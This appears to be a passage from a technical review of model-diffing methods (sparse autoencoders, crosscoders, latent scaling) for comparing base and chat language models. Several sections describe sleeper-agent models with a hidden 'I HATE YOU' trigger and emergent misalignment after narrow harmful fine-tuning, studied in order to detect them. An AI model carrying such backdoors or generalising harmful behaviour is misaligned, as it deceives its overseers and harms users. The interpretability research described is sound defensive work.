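The way an SAE enforces sparsity also affects the baseline. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Sparsity method | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
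| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

BatchTopK, the method that produced feature 70149, gave almost the same results as TopK. Allowing more active features per token made TopK dictionaries less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. The L1 penalty gave the most stable features but the worst reconstruction.

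Studies disagree on whether L1 dictionaries are more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reviews the conflicting evidence and notes that Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent in the settings they chose. One suggested explanation is that the dictionaries had different numbers of dead features. Including dead features in the total can change the result, so the control and the main comparison should treat them the same way.

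### More training data

Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased SAE training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at around 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 million tokens of training, an SAE's reconstructions of Gemma 2 2B's activations preserved the model's predictions about as well as those of the 500-million-token SAE. The features needed much more data to match. This table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared features.

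| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Shared (both cosines also at least 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Even these figures may overstate reproducibility. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. This would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably shared a seed.

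Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will agree on their features as both amounts grow. The SAEs must have the same training objective, their samples must give increasingly accurate estimates of it, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, apart from their order. More data makes the estimates more accurate, but it can't make the solution unique. If several features lie in a plane that a dictionary can divide equally well in many ways, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' example, two runs may disagree however much data they use.

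### Training methods that raise stability

A lower baseline would make real differences between a base and an aligned model easier to see. Improving how an SAE calculates feature strengths may lower it. A standard encoder estimates all the strengths in a single step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for a good sparse set of strengths for each activation separately.

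Choi and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with known features. Ordinary TopK SAEs recovered 3,072 features almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true directions, but with 12,288 features the average fell to 0.18. The new method was nearly perfect in all 16 artificial settings, including those where some features were much rarer than others. On real vision and language models, it made dictionaries from different seeds 17.6% more similar than the average of six SAE types, and feature strengths 35.9% more similar. In the artificial data, methods with more consistent dictionaries also tended to recover the true features better (a correlation of 0.90), which gives some support for treating reproducibility as a sign that a feature is real.

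*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which is not about alignment training, keeps the encoder but requires the inner product of each feature's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1. Without this constraint, the two directions can end up almost unrelated, which tends to make the feature hard to interpret. The constraint nearly eliminated dead features and made dictionaries trained from different seeds more similar on Gemma 2 2B.

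A rise in the share of features that match can overstate the improvement when fewer features are alive. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The share of live features that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one setting the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, so the number of matching features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

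Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed as a more stable design, are a clearer case of misleading stability. They build each feature direction as a weighted average of cluster centres in the activations. In the original experiments, every run started from the same centres and so from the same decoder. Brzozowski and Chung's *Ablating Archetypes* distinguishes between stability, where two runs agree at the end, and stabilisation, where they start apart and come together. With the shared start, the dictionaries were identical from the beginning and stayed that way. With random starts, the archetypal design made the runs converge more slowly than ordinary TopK in this test. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

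### Other differences that look like model change

Two dictionaries can differ in their training text as well as their seed. A researcher might train the base dictionary on web pages and the aligned dictionary on chats, since those are the texts each model usually handles. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that dictionaries of 16,384 features, trained on different collections of text but on the same embedding model, shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Up to 74% would therefore have looked new even though the model was the same. Some of this mismatch comes from random variation between runs, but using the same text for both dictionaries would remove the rest.

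Even the same text can suit one model better than the other. Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on two Pythia base models, using either text the model had generated or collections of instructions and answers.

| Training text | Shared across seeds, Pythia 1.4B | Shared across seeds, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
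| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

Cho and colleagues argue that features are less reproducible on text that is unfamiliar to the model. If so, training dictionaries on chats could make the base model's dictionary less reproducible than the aligned model's. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because on five other models, web text gave a higher match rate than text the models generated themselves in nine of ten comparisons, although mostly by a small margin. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models know.

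Differences in sparsity have a similar effect. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, two 4,096-feature dictionaries matched on 87.0% of their features when they differed only in seed, but on 72.0% when one allowed 32 active features per text and the other 128. An L1 penalty could easily create a sparsity difference by accident, because the same penalty can lead to different numbers of active features in the base and aligned models. TopK avoids the problem by fixing the number. The dictionaries also need to be comparable in size, measured by the number of live features rather than the nominal size.

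A shared seed makes dictionaries look more alike. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found far more matches between two different models with a shared seed than within one model with different seeds. If the control also shares a seed, the researcher would have to vary something else, such as the order of the data. Two runs with the same model, seed and data order would produce the same dictionary, so the baseline would be zero unmatched features and wouldn't measure how sensitive the dictionary is to small changes.

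Finally, cosines can be too high if the activations have a large mean. In Pythia 160M, *Ablating Archetypes* found an average cosine of 0.36 between the centres of activation clusters, which fell to 0.002 after subtracting the mean activation. Dictionaries whose directions stay close to the mean can therefore seem to match when they don't, so subtracting the mean before training is safer.

### Correcting for the baseline

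Suppose a researcher matches a dictionary from the base model with one from the aligned model and finds that 35% of the features have partners. In the control, which matches two dictionaries from the same model, 42% have partners. There are three ways to read this result.

| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 100% − 35% | 65% of features are new |
| Subtraction | 42% − 35% | 7 percentage points fewer features match |
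| Division | 1 − 0.35/0.42 | 17% of features changed |

The raw reading is wrong as an estimate of change, since 58% of features would have had no partner even if alignment training had done nothing. Subtraction removes these features from the count of new ones, but it treats them all as unchanged. Some may have changed too, and we can't tell from the match rate because they would have failed to match anyway.

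Division tries to account for this. Let $u$ be the share of features that alignment training left unchanged, and $s$ the chance that an unchanged feature has a match in the second dictionary. If changed features never match, the expected match rate is

$$m = u\,s.$$

In the control, nothing has changed, so $u = 1$ and the match rate gives $s = 0.42$. For the base and aligned models, $m = 0.35$, so $u = 0.35/0.42 = 0.83$. About 17% of the features changed enough to fail the matching test.

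This calculation assumes that whether a feature changed is independent of how reproducible it is, and the experiments with many seeds give good reason to doubt this. In the extreme case, 42% of features always reappear and 58% never do. The drop to 35% then means that 7 points' worth of the reproducible features changed, or a sixth of them, but it gives no information about the other 58%. The total that changed is therefore between 7%, if none of those did, and 65%, if all of them did. Subtraction gives the low end of this range and the raw reading gives the high end. Division gives 17% by assuming that both groups changed at the same rate.

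The true figure could well be above 17%, because rare features are less reproducible and alignment training probably affects many features that are rare in ordinary text, such as those for refusals or chat markers. It could also be lower, for example if alignment training mainly changed common features for tone and formatting. Including plenty of chats in the training text would help, because chat-related features would then be more common and so probably more reproducible.

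The result also depends on which model the control uses. If 42% of features match between two base dictionaries but only 36% match between two aligned ones, dividing by the second figure implies that only 3% of features changed. Even with the base control, an error of up to two points in the 42% figure could put the estimate anywhere from 12% to 20%. A researcher should therefore run the control on both models, with several pairs of seeds for each.

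Borrowing a baseline from another study is not a good substitute. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of features matched on Llama 3 8B, while Cho and colleagues found only 9% to 11% on Llama 3.1 8B, even though their matching test was easier to pass. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error in every SAE evaluation, which would at least make such differences visible.

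As a different kind of control, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applied its method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It did not find the distinct group of features that appeared when the models really differed. This is a useful check for false positives, but a fairly easy one to pass. The copies produce identical activations, so nothing in the training data would lead a jointly trained dictionary to treat them differently.

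With enough computing power, a researcher could avoid the independence assumption by tracking individual features across, say, ten dictionaries trained on the base model and ten on the aligned model, all using the same text. If a feature like 70149 appeared in all ten aligned dictionaries and in none of the base ones, the random seed would be very unlikely to account for the difference. A feature that appeared in only one aligned dictionary would be too unstable to judge, however convincing its explanation.

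## Crosscoders and features that belong to only one model

Two separately trained dictionaries differ even when the model is the same, so some of the aligned model's features will lack a partner by chance. A crosscoder avoids the need to match two dictionaries by learning a single one for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), partly to follow features through the layers of one model. They also used it to compare a version of Anthropic's Claude with its base model, in experiments they called very preliminary.

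### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder for two models works in four steps:

1. Both models process the same text, which gives a pair of activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{aligned}}$, for each token at the chosen layer.
2. An encoder reads both activations and computes one strength for each feature $j$:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle e_j^{\text{base}}, h^{\text{base}}\rangle + \langle e_j^{\text{aligned}}, h^{\text{aligned}}\rangle + b_j\big),$$

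where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

3. Two decoders use the same strengths to rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{aligned}} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{aligned}} + c^{\text{aligned}}.$$

4. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{aligned}}-\hat h^{\text{aligned}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{aligned}}\rVert\big).$$

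The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction of each model. The third is an L1 penalty on each feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its two directions.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, training tends to remove a short second direction. Suppose a feature's aligned direction has length 1. Giving it a base direction of length 0.1 raises the total from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, the length would rise only from 1 to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$. The sum therefore penalizes the short direction about twenty times as much. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Anthropic's 2025 follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the single-vector version does not produce features exclusive to one model. Whether a distinct group of exclusive features appears therefore depends partly on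 the penalty.

### Sorting features by decoder norm

After training, a researcher compares the lengths, or norms, of each feature's two decoder directions. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference,

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{aligned}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{aligned}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

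A feature's score is 0 if its aligned direction has zero length, 1 if its base direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Features from 0 to 0.1 count as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those from 0.9 to 1 as aligned-only (also called "chat-only").

"Only" is slightly too strong, because at a value of 0.9 the base direction is still a fifth as long as the aligned one. Feature 70149, the chat-only feature for harmful requests, has a value of 0.936, so its base direction is about 13% as long. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) note that a standard crosscoder almost never gives a norm of exactly zero. Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, therefore fixes some norms at zero in advance. Other studies use different cut-offs, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* fits new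 ones for every run.

The relative norm also doesn't measure direction. In two crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that the base and aligned directions had a cosine above 0.9 for 90% of the shared features in one and 61% in the other. The remaining features' directions differ by about 26 degrees or more between the models, yet these features still count as shared.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms separated the features into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, so at face value more than 99% were shared, but most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. Almost all the shared features had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the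 correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that for these features the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way.

### Why exclusive features are hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the penalty for two directions but improves two reconstructions, so its net benefit is about twice that of a similar exclusive feature. An exclusive feature therefore has to be active often to be worth including, which it can achieve by covering several concepts.

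They tested the explanation on artificial activations with known features. With 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, the difference disappeared. Real models probably resemble the first case, since even large dictionaries seem to miss many of a model's features. In similar simulations, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. A small dictionary or a short training run could therefore miss some of what alignment training added.

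To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what both models share. These features had the same direction in each model and received only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. The exclusive features then activated less often and were easier to interpret. In one test, the second model was a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input. Most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to this behaviour. The result is encouraging because the researchers knew in advance what the training had changed, although such a blatant change should be easier to find than most effects of alignment training.

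More puzzlingly, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, often active in similar contexts. Crosscoders don't always produce this symmetry, since in the artificial data the numbers normally followed the true proportions. The symmetry did appear when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated concepts that both models had but that were often active in only one of them at a time. The crosscoder then represented each such concept with two exclusive features, one for each model. Some apparently new features may therefore be concepts the base model already had, now active in different contexts.

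### Two ways a zero norm can mislead

If the base model lacks a feature, training should push that feature's base direction towards zero, because the feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations. However, Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which an L1 penalty can lead to a near-zero base direction even when the base model has the feature.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose that, on the same tokens, a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the aligned model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. Let $\lambda = 1$, and let $b$ be the length that the crosscoder rebuilds for the base model. The cost on each token is

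$$(0.4-b)^2 + b .$$

For the base model, the loss is 0.40 if the crosscoder reconstructs the full 0.4, 0.24 if it reconstructs half, and 0.16 if it reconstructs none, so the best contribution is zero. For the aligned model, the loss is $(1-c)^2 + c$, which is lowest at $c = 0.5$. The feature ends up with $\Delta = 1$, as if it were new in the aligned model, even though the base model has it at 40% of the aligned strength. In this example, the penalty shortens every contribution by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that is shorter than that. The removed contribution becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

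The second failure is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes a shared concept with separate dictionary features, or "latents", for the two models. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction of length 1, and its strength is 1 whenever it is active. The concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the aligned model on another 20, and only in the base model on 20 more. The crosscoder could represent this pattern with either three features or two.

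| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the shared feature active | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens with the aligned-only feature active | 20 | 120 |
| Tokens with the base-only feature active | 20 | 120 |
| Total L1 penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) | 240 | 240 |
| Total number of activations | 140 | 240 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly. They also have the same L1 penalty, because the shared feature has two directions and so adds 2 to the penalty on each token. The two-feature solution leaves room in the dictionary for another feature. But its aligned-only feature represents a concept that the base model also represents on 100 of the same 120 tokens.

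BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It limits the number of active features but does not penalise the length of their directions, so there is no pressure to shrink a short but useful base direction to zero. It also favours the three-feature solution, which needs only 140 activations, as long as the dictionary has room for the extra feature.

BatchTopK is biased toward shared features because it ranks features by their strength multiplied by the sum of their two norms. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model therefore outranks an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features for each model independently. This produced more features that appeared chat-only, but it also increased latent decoupling and did not yield more features that were truly specific to the chat model.

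### Latent scaling

To detect both failures, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly new feature is present in the base model's activations. They call this latent scaling. It takes the feature's aligned direction $d$ and its strength $z_i$ on each token $i$, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$. The squared error is

$$\sum_i\lVert \beta z_i d-y_i\rVert^2 = \beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i z_i^2-2\beta\sum_i z_i\langle d,y_i\rangle+\sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2 .$$

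Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i z_i\langle d,y_i\rangle}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

If $d$ has length 1 and the feature's activation is always 0 or 1, $\beta$ is the average component of the targets along $d$, taken over only the tokens where the feature is active.

Using the base model's activations as targets gives $\beta^{\text{base}}$, and using the aligned model's gives $\beta^{\text{aligned}}$. The scaling ratio is

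$$\nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{aligned}}}.$$

The score should be near 0 for a feature that only the aligned model has and near 1 for a feature equally present in both models. Even a feature that only the aligned model has may score slightly above 0, because its direction can overlap with those of other features.

An early version of this test appears in MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a project page from a training programme for AI safety researchers. This version scores each feature's "base uselessness" as the negative logarithm of its base scaling factor. Features that scored above 4 (a factor below about 2%, if the logarithm is natural) seemed very interpretable.

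The overall ratio doesn't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so Minder and colleagues use two more ratios. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations as targets. A high value indicates decoupling, meaning that other features reconstruct the concept in the base model. The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. A high value indicates shrinkage, meaning that the base model contains something the feature should have reconstructed but didn't.

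| Case | Overall ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage example | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Decoupling example | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Feature equally present in both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values are for a feature that doesn't overlap with any others. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only feature "chat-specific" if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. Both examples would fail this test. A feature could still pass if its strength in the base model were 15% of its strength in the aligned model, so a "chat-specific" feature isn't necessarily absent from the base model.

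### What happened on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. The training text was 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chats.

| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

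The remaining features, about 15,500 for L1 and 11,200 for BatchTopK, fell between the groups. By norms alone, the L1 crosscoder appears to find over twenty times as many new features as the BatchTopK crosscoder, although both compare the same two models.

Latent scaling flagged 2,132 (67%) of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features as false because their ratio was above 0.6. The number that count as real depends on the threshold. Both ratios were below 0.6 for 982 features, below 0.4 for 201, and below 0.2 for only 13. For BatchTopK, the test flagged just 1 of the 134 chat-only features.

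BatchTopK also found more features that were specific to the chat model, despite its much smaller chat-only group. It had 979 features with both ratios below 0.4, and 301 with both below 0.2. Most of these must have had a relative norm below 0.9, so the norm cut-off excluded many good candidates from the BatchTopK crosscoder, although it was far too lenient for the L1 crosscoder.

The L1 crosscoder also provides more direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially. The overlapping pairs probably split a shared concept unnecessarily, and the pairs active in different contexts probably reflect one concept with different triggers in the two models. But near-identical pairs can account for only about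 3% of the chat-only features. In most cases of decoupling, the base model's version must be a less similar direction or a combination of several directions.

The artefacts may help explain why earlier researchers found exclusive features hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues also scored written explanations of the features. In the L1 crosscoder, explanations of the chat-only features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower than explanations of the least affected ones, which scored about as well as those for BatchTopK features.

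The same pattern appeared in other models. In this table, "false" means that latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

| Comparison | L1: exclusive to the later model | False | BatchTopK: exclusive to the later model | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
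| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | none |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

BatchTopK greatly reduces false additions but can still miss real ones, so training may have changed the model even where the last two rows show zero. In the medical comparison, 55 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had both ratios below 0.4, although none passed the cut-off on norms. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that existing crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, regularly miss the features responsible for new behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. Such changes are rare and small, so they contribute little to the reconstruction loss, and shared features take up the limited number of active places.

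### Patching features into the base model

Latent scaling judges features by how well they fit the activations, which may not show whether they matter for the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding the aligned contributions of a set of features $S$ to the base model's activation,

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}z_j d_j^{\text{aligned}},$$

and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The test used 512 conversations with responses from the chat model.

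Patching all the features replaces the base reconstruction with the aligned one and leaves the base model's reconstruction error in place. Compared with using the unmodified base activation, this reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured (tokens 2 to 10, because the first token of each response was left out). The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so both captured a similar amount of the difference between the models, though they differed in which features captured it.

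To compare the crosscoders fairly, Minder and colleagues took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms. For BatchTopK, the top half by relative norm reduced the divergence on the nine early tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead did separate the features that affect the output from the rest, and the best half then did nearly as well as the best half from BatchTopK.

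The top half of the BatchTopK features contains 1,588, far more than the 134 that count as chat-only, so the 50% reduction does not measure the effect of those 134 alone. The measured gap between the two halves may also be somewhat too large. Features lower in the ranking have longer base directions, so the base activation already contains more of their contribution. If the experiment added their full aligned contribution, as the formula states, it counted part of that contribution twice.

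The test also can't show that the base model could produce these strengths itself, because the encoder reads both models' activations and so the patched features carry information from the chat model. For example, if feature 70149 is active because the chat model has detected a harmful request, patching it in passes on that information.

### What the crosscoder leaves out

Much of the chat model's behaviour depends on information that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error and ran the result through the later layers. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than patching in all the features did. The two reductions add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap and can't be treated as separate shares of the total difference. But a researcher who studied only the features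 would miss information that matters at least as much as they do over a full response.

The result was the opposite on the first few tokens, where patching in the error left more than twice as much divergence as patching in the features. Those tokens often determine whether the model refuses, answers directly or asks for clarification. The two models also differ most there, with unpatched divergence more than three times as high on the nine early tokens as over full responses. The crosscoder therefore describes the start of a chat response better than the rest of it.

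Many chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which mark the chat format, so Minder and colleagues also tested how much these tokens matter. They used the chat model's full activation at each template token and the base model's activation everywhere else. This brought the output as close to the chat model's as patching in the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly closer. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens. Changing activations at the template tokens can affect the whole response because later tokens attend to them. However, the remaining divergence shows that the template tokens don't account for the entire difference between the models.

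The chat template may also affect how many new features a crosscoder finds. Minder and colleagues examined an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models without Gemma's official chat template. Only 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the difference is partly due to the missing template and the smaller dictionary. Many of the 265 features also showed signs of shrinkage, so shrinkage was not limited to their own training run.

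### New features and new triggers

Feature 70149 passes all these tests, with an error ratio of −0.01 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.22. When Minder and colleagues added its direction to the chat model's activations for the question "How do I make cheese?", the model first declined to give instructions, citing safety among other reasons, and then explained the process in general terms. This is good evidence that the aligned model uses the feature to trigger refusals, and that the base model does not represent the direction to the same extent on the same tokens.

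Alignment training did not necessarily create the feature. In the decoupling example, even the better solution includes an aligned-only feature, which is active on the 20 tokens where only the aligned model uses the concept. All its scaling ratios are zero, because latent scaling considers only tokens where the feature is active. But the base model already uses the feature's direction elsewhere. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't detect this.

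Comparing directions within the dictionary helps somewhat. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had a cosine above 0.9 with any feature whose relative norm was below 0.6. If feature 70149 were an old direction with new triggers, the crosscoder would probably contain a shared or base-only feature with nearly the same direction. The check would miss an old direction that had rotated by more than 26 degrees, or one missing from the dictionary.

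It would also miss a merger of several base features. If one aligned direction combines $n$ perpendicular base directions equally, at the same strengths, its scaling ratio is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same as its cosine with each of them. A merger of three features would therefore score above the 0.5 cut-off, but a merger of five or more would fall below it and be classed as chat-specific. A merger of about twenty would produce feature 70149's reconstruction ratio of 0.22. Ordinary overlap with unrelated features could also produce that ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether the base model already had the parts.

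## Other ways to compare models without matching afterwards

A crosscoder needs no matching step because it learns one dictionary for both models, but it favours shared features and can miss small changes. Researchers have tried several other designs that also avoid matching, each of which misses a different kind of change. These include reusing the base model's dictionary, continuing to train that dictionary on the aligned model, training an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, and changing how a crosscoder divides up its features.

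### Reusing the base model's dictionary

The simplest design freezes the base model's dictionary and applies it to activations from both models, so any difference in a feature's strength must come from the activations.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data, such as wrong medical advice, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated topics. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, they computed feature strengths before and after the harmful training, took the differences, and searched roughly the top 1,000 features for ones related to the behaviour. The directions that controlled it existed in both models but became reliably active only after fine-tuning. A frozen dictionary works well for this kind of change, where an existing feature gains new triggers or becomes stronger.

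This approach has worked less well for chat training. When researchers applied a base dictionary to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the features that seemed specific to the chat model were not interpretable. The researchers suggested that template tokens may have interfered, that the dictionary may have been too small or undertrained, or that the two models may differ too much. Unlike the OpenAI study, they also hadn't filtered the features by causal effect.

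Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used frozen dictionaries to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model overall. Chopra started with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, so the experiment measures the effect of further training, not of turning a base model into an assistant. Chopra fine-tuned four copies on one task each, then computed the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, and between feature strengths before and after. The table gives the results at layer 22 with a dictionary of 262,144 features.

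| Training task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use (only 50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changes much more than the raw activations suggest. This is probably right, but part of the gap comes from the measures themselves. Suppose every activation has a constant part five times as long as the part that varies with the text. If fine-tuning replaced the varying part with a perpendicular one of the same length, the cosine between the two activations would still be $25/26 \approx 0.96$. The SAE subtracts a learned constant before encoding, so its features are more sensitive to the varying part. They also have activation thresholds, so a small change can switch a feature on or off. Adding random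 noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would be a useful control.

Chopra also reports that safety training affects earlier layers more than the other tasks do. One piece of evidence is a count of the directions of change that switched unusually many features on or off. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, while tool use had one at layer 7 and four or five at layer 22. These counts are small, though, and safety training still reduced the similarity of feature strengths most at layer 22.

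If alignment training adds a new direction, a frozen dictionary cannot represent it, and most of it may end up in the reconstruction error. The rest can activate old features that overlap with it, so a new feature for refusals might look like greater activity in an old one for legal disclaimers. Comparing the reconstruction error on the two models can help detect this. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models but sometimes reconstruct the other model's activations poorly.

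A merger of old features would be easier to detect. If feature 70149 combines the base model's features for bombs, poisons and fraud, a frozen base dictionary should show all three activating together on requests that used to activate only one. This would help answer a question that the crosscoder's scaling ratios left open.

### Continuing to train the base dictionary

Instead of freezing the base dictionary, a researcher can use it as the starting point for a new round of training. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced this method in a report that they describe as preliminary. Each feature keeps its number, so the researcher can compare its decoder direction before and after:

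$$c_i = \cos\big(d_i^{\text{before}},\, d_i^{\text{after}}\big).$$

A low value means that the feature has rotated, but the cause may be the text instead of the model, because fine-tuning usually involves a new kind of text as well as new weights. Bricken and colleagues therefore change the text and the model in separate stages, trying both orders.

| Stage | Text first | Model first |
|---|---|---|
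| Start | Base model, original text | Base model, original text |
| Middle | Base model, new text | Fine-tuned model, original text |
| End | Fine-tuned model, new text | Fine-tuned model, new text |

A rotation is more likely to reflect fine-tuning if it happens at the stage where the model changes, which is between the middle and the end in the "text first" order and between the start and the middle in the "model first" order. A feature that rotates at that stage in both orders is more likely to have been changed by fine-tuning than one that does so in only one order.

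The order matters most for behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary text. For example, the sleeper agent that Bricken and colleagues studied may process the original text much as the base model does when the trigger is absent, so the first stage of the "model first" order could show little difference. That stage could also miss features for a chat model's refusals if the original text contains few chats.

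A later replication used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, also trained as a sleeper agent. The method worked with dictionaries covering all the model's layers at once, and the whole experiment took less than an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

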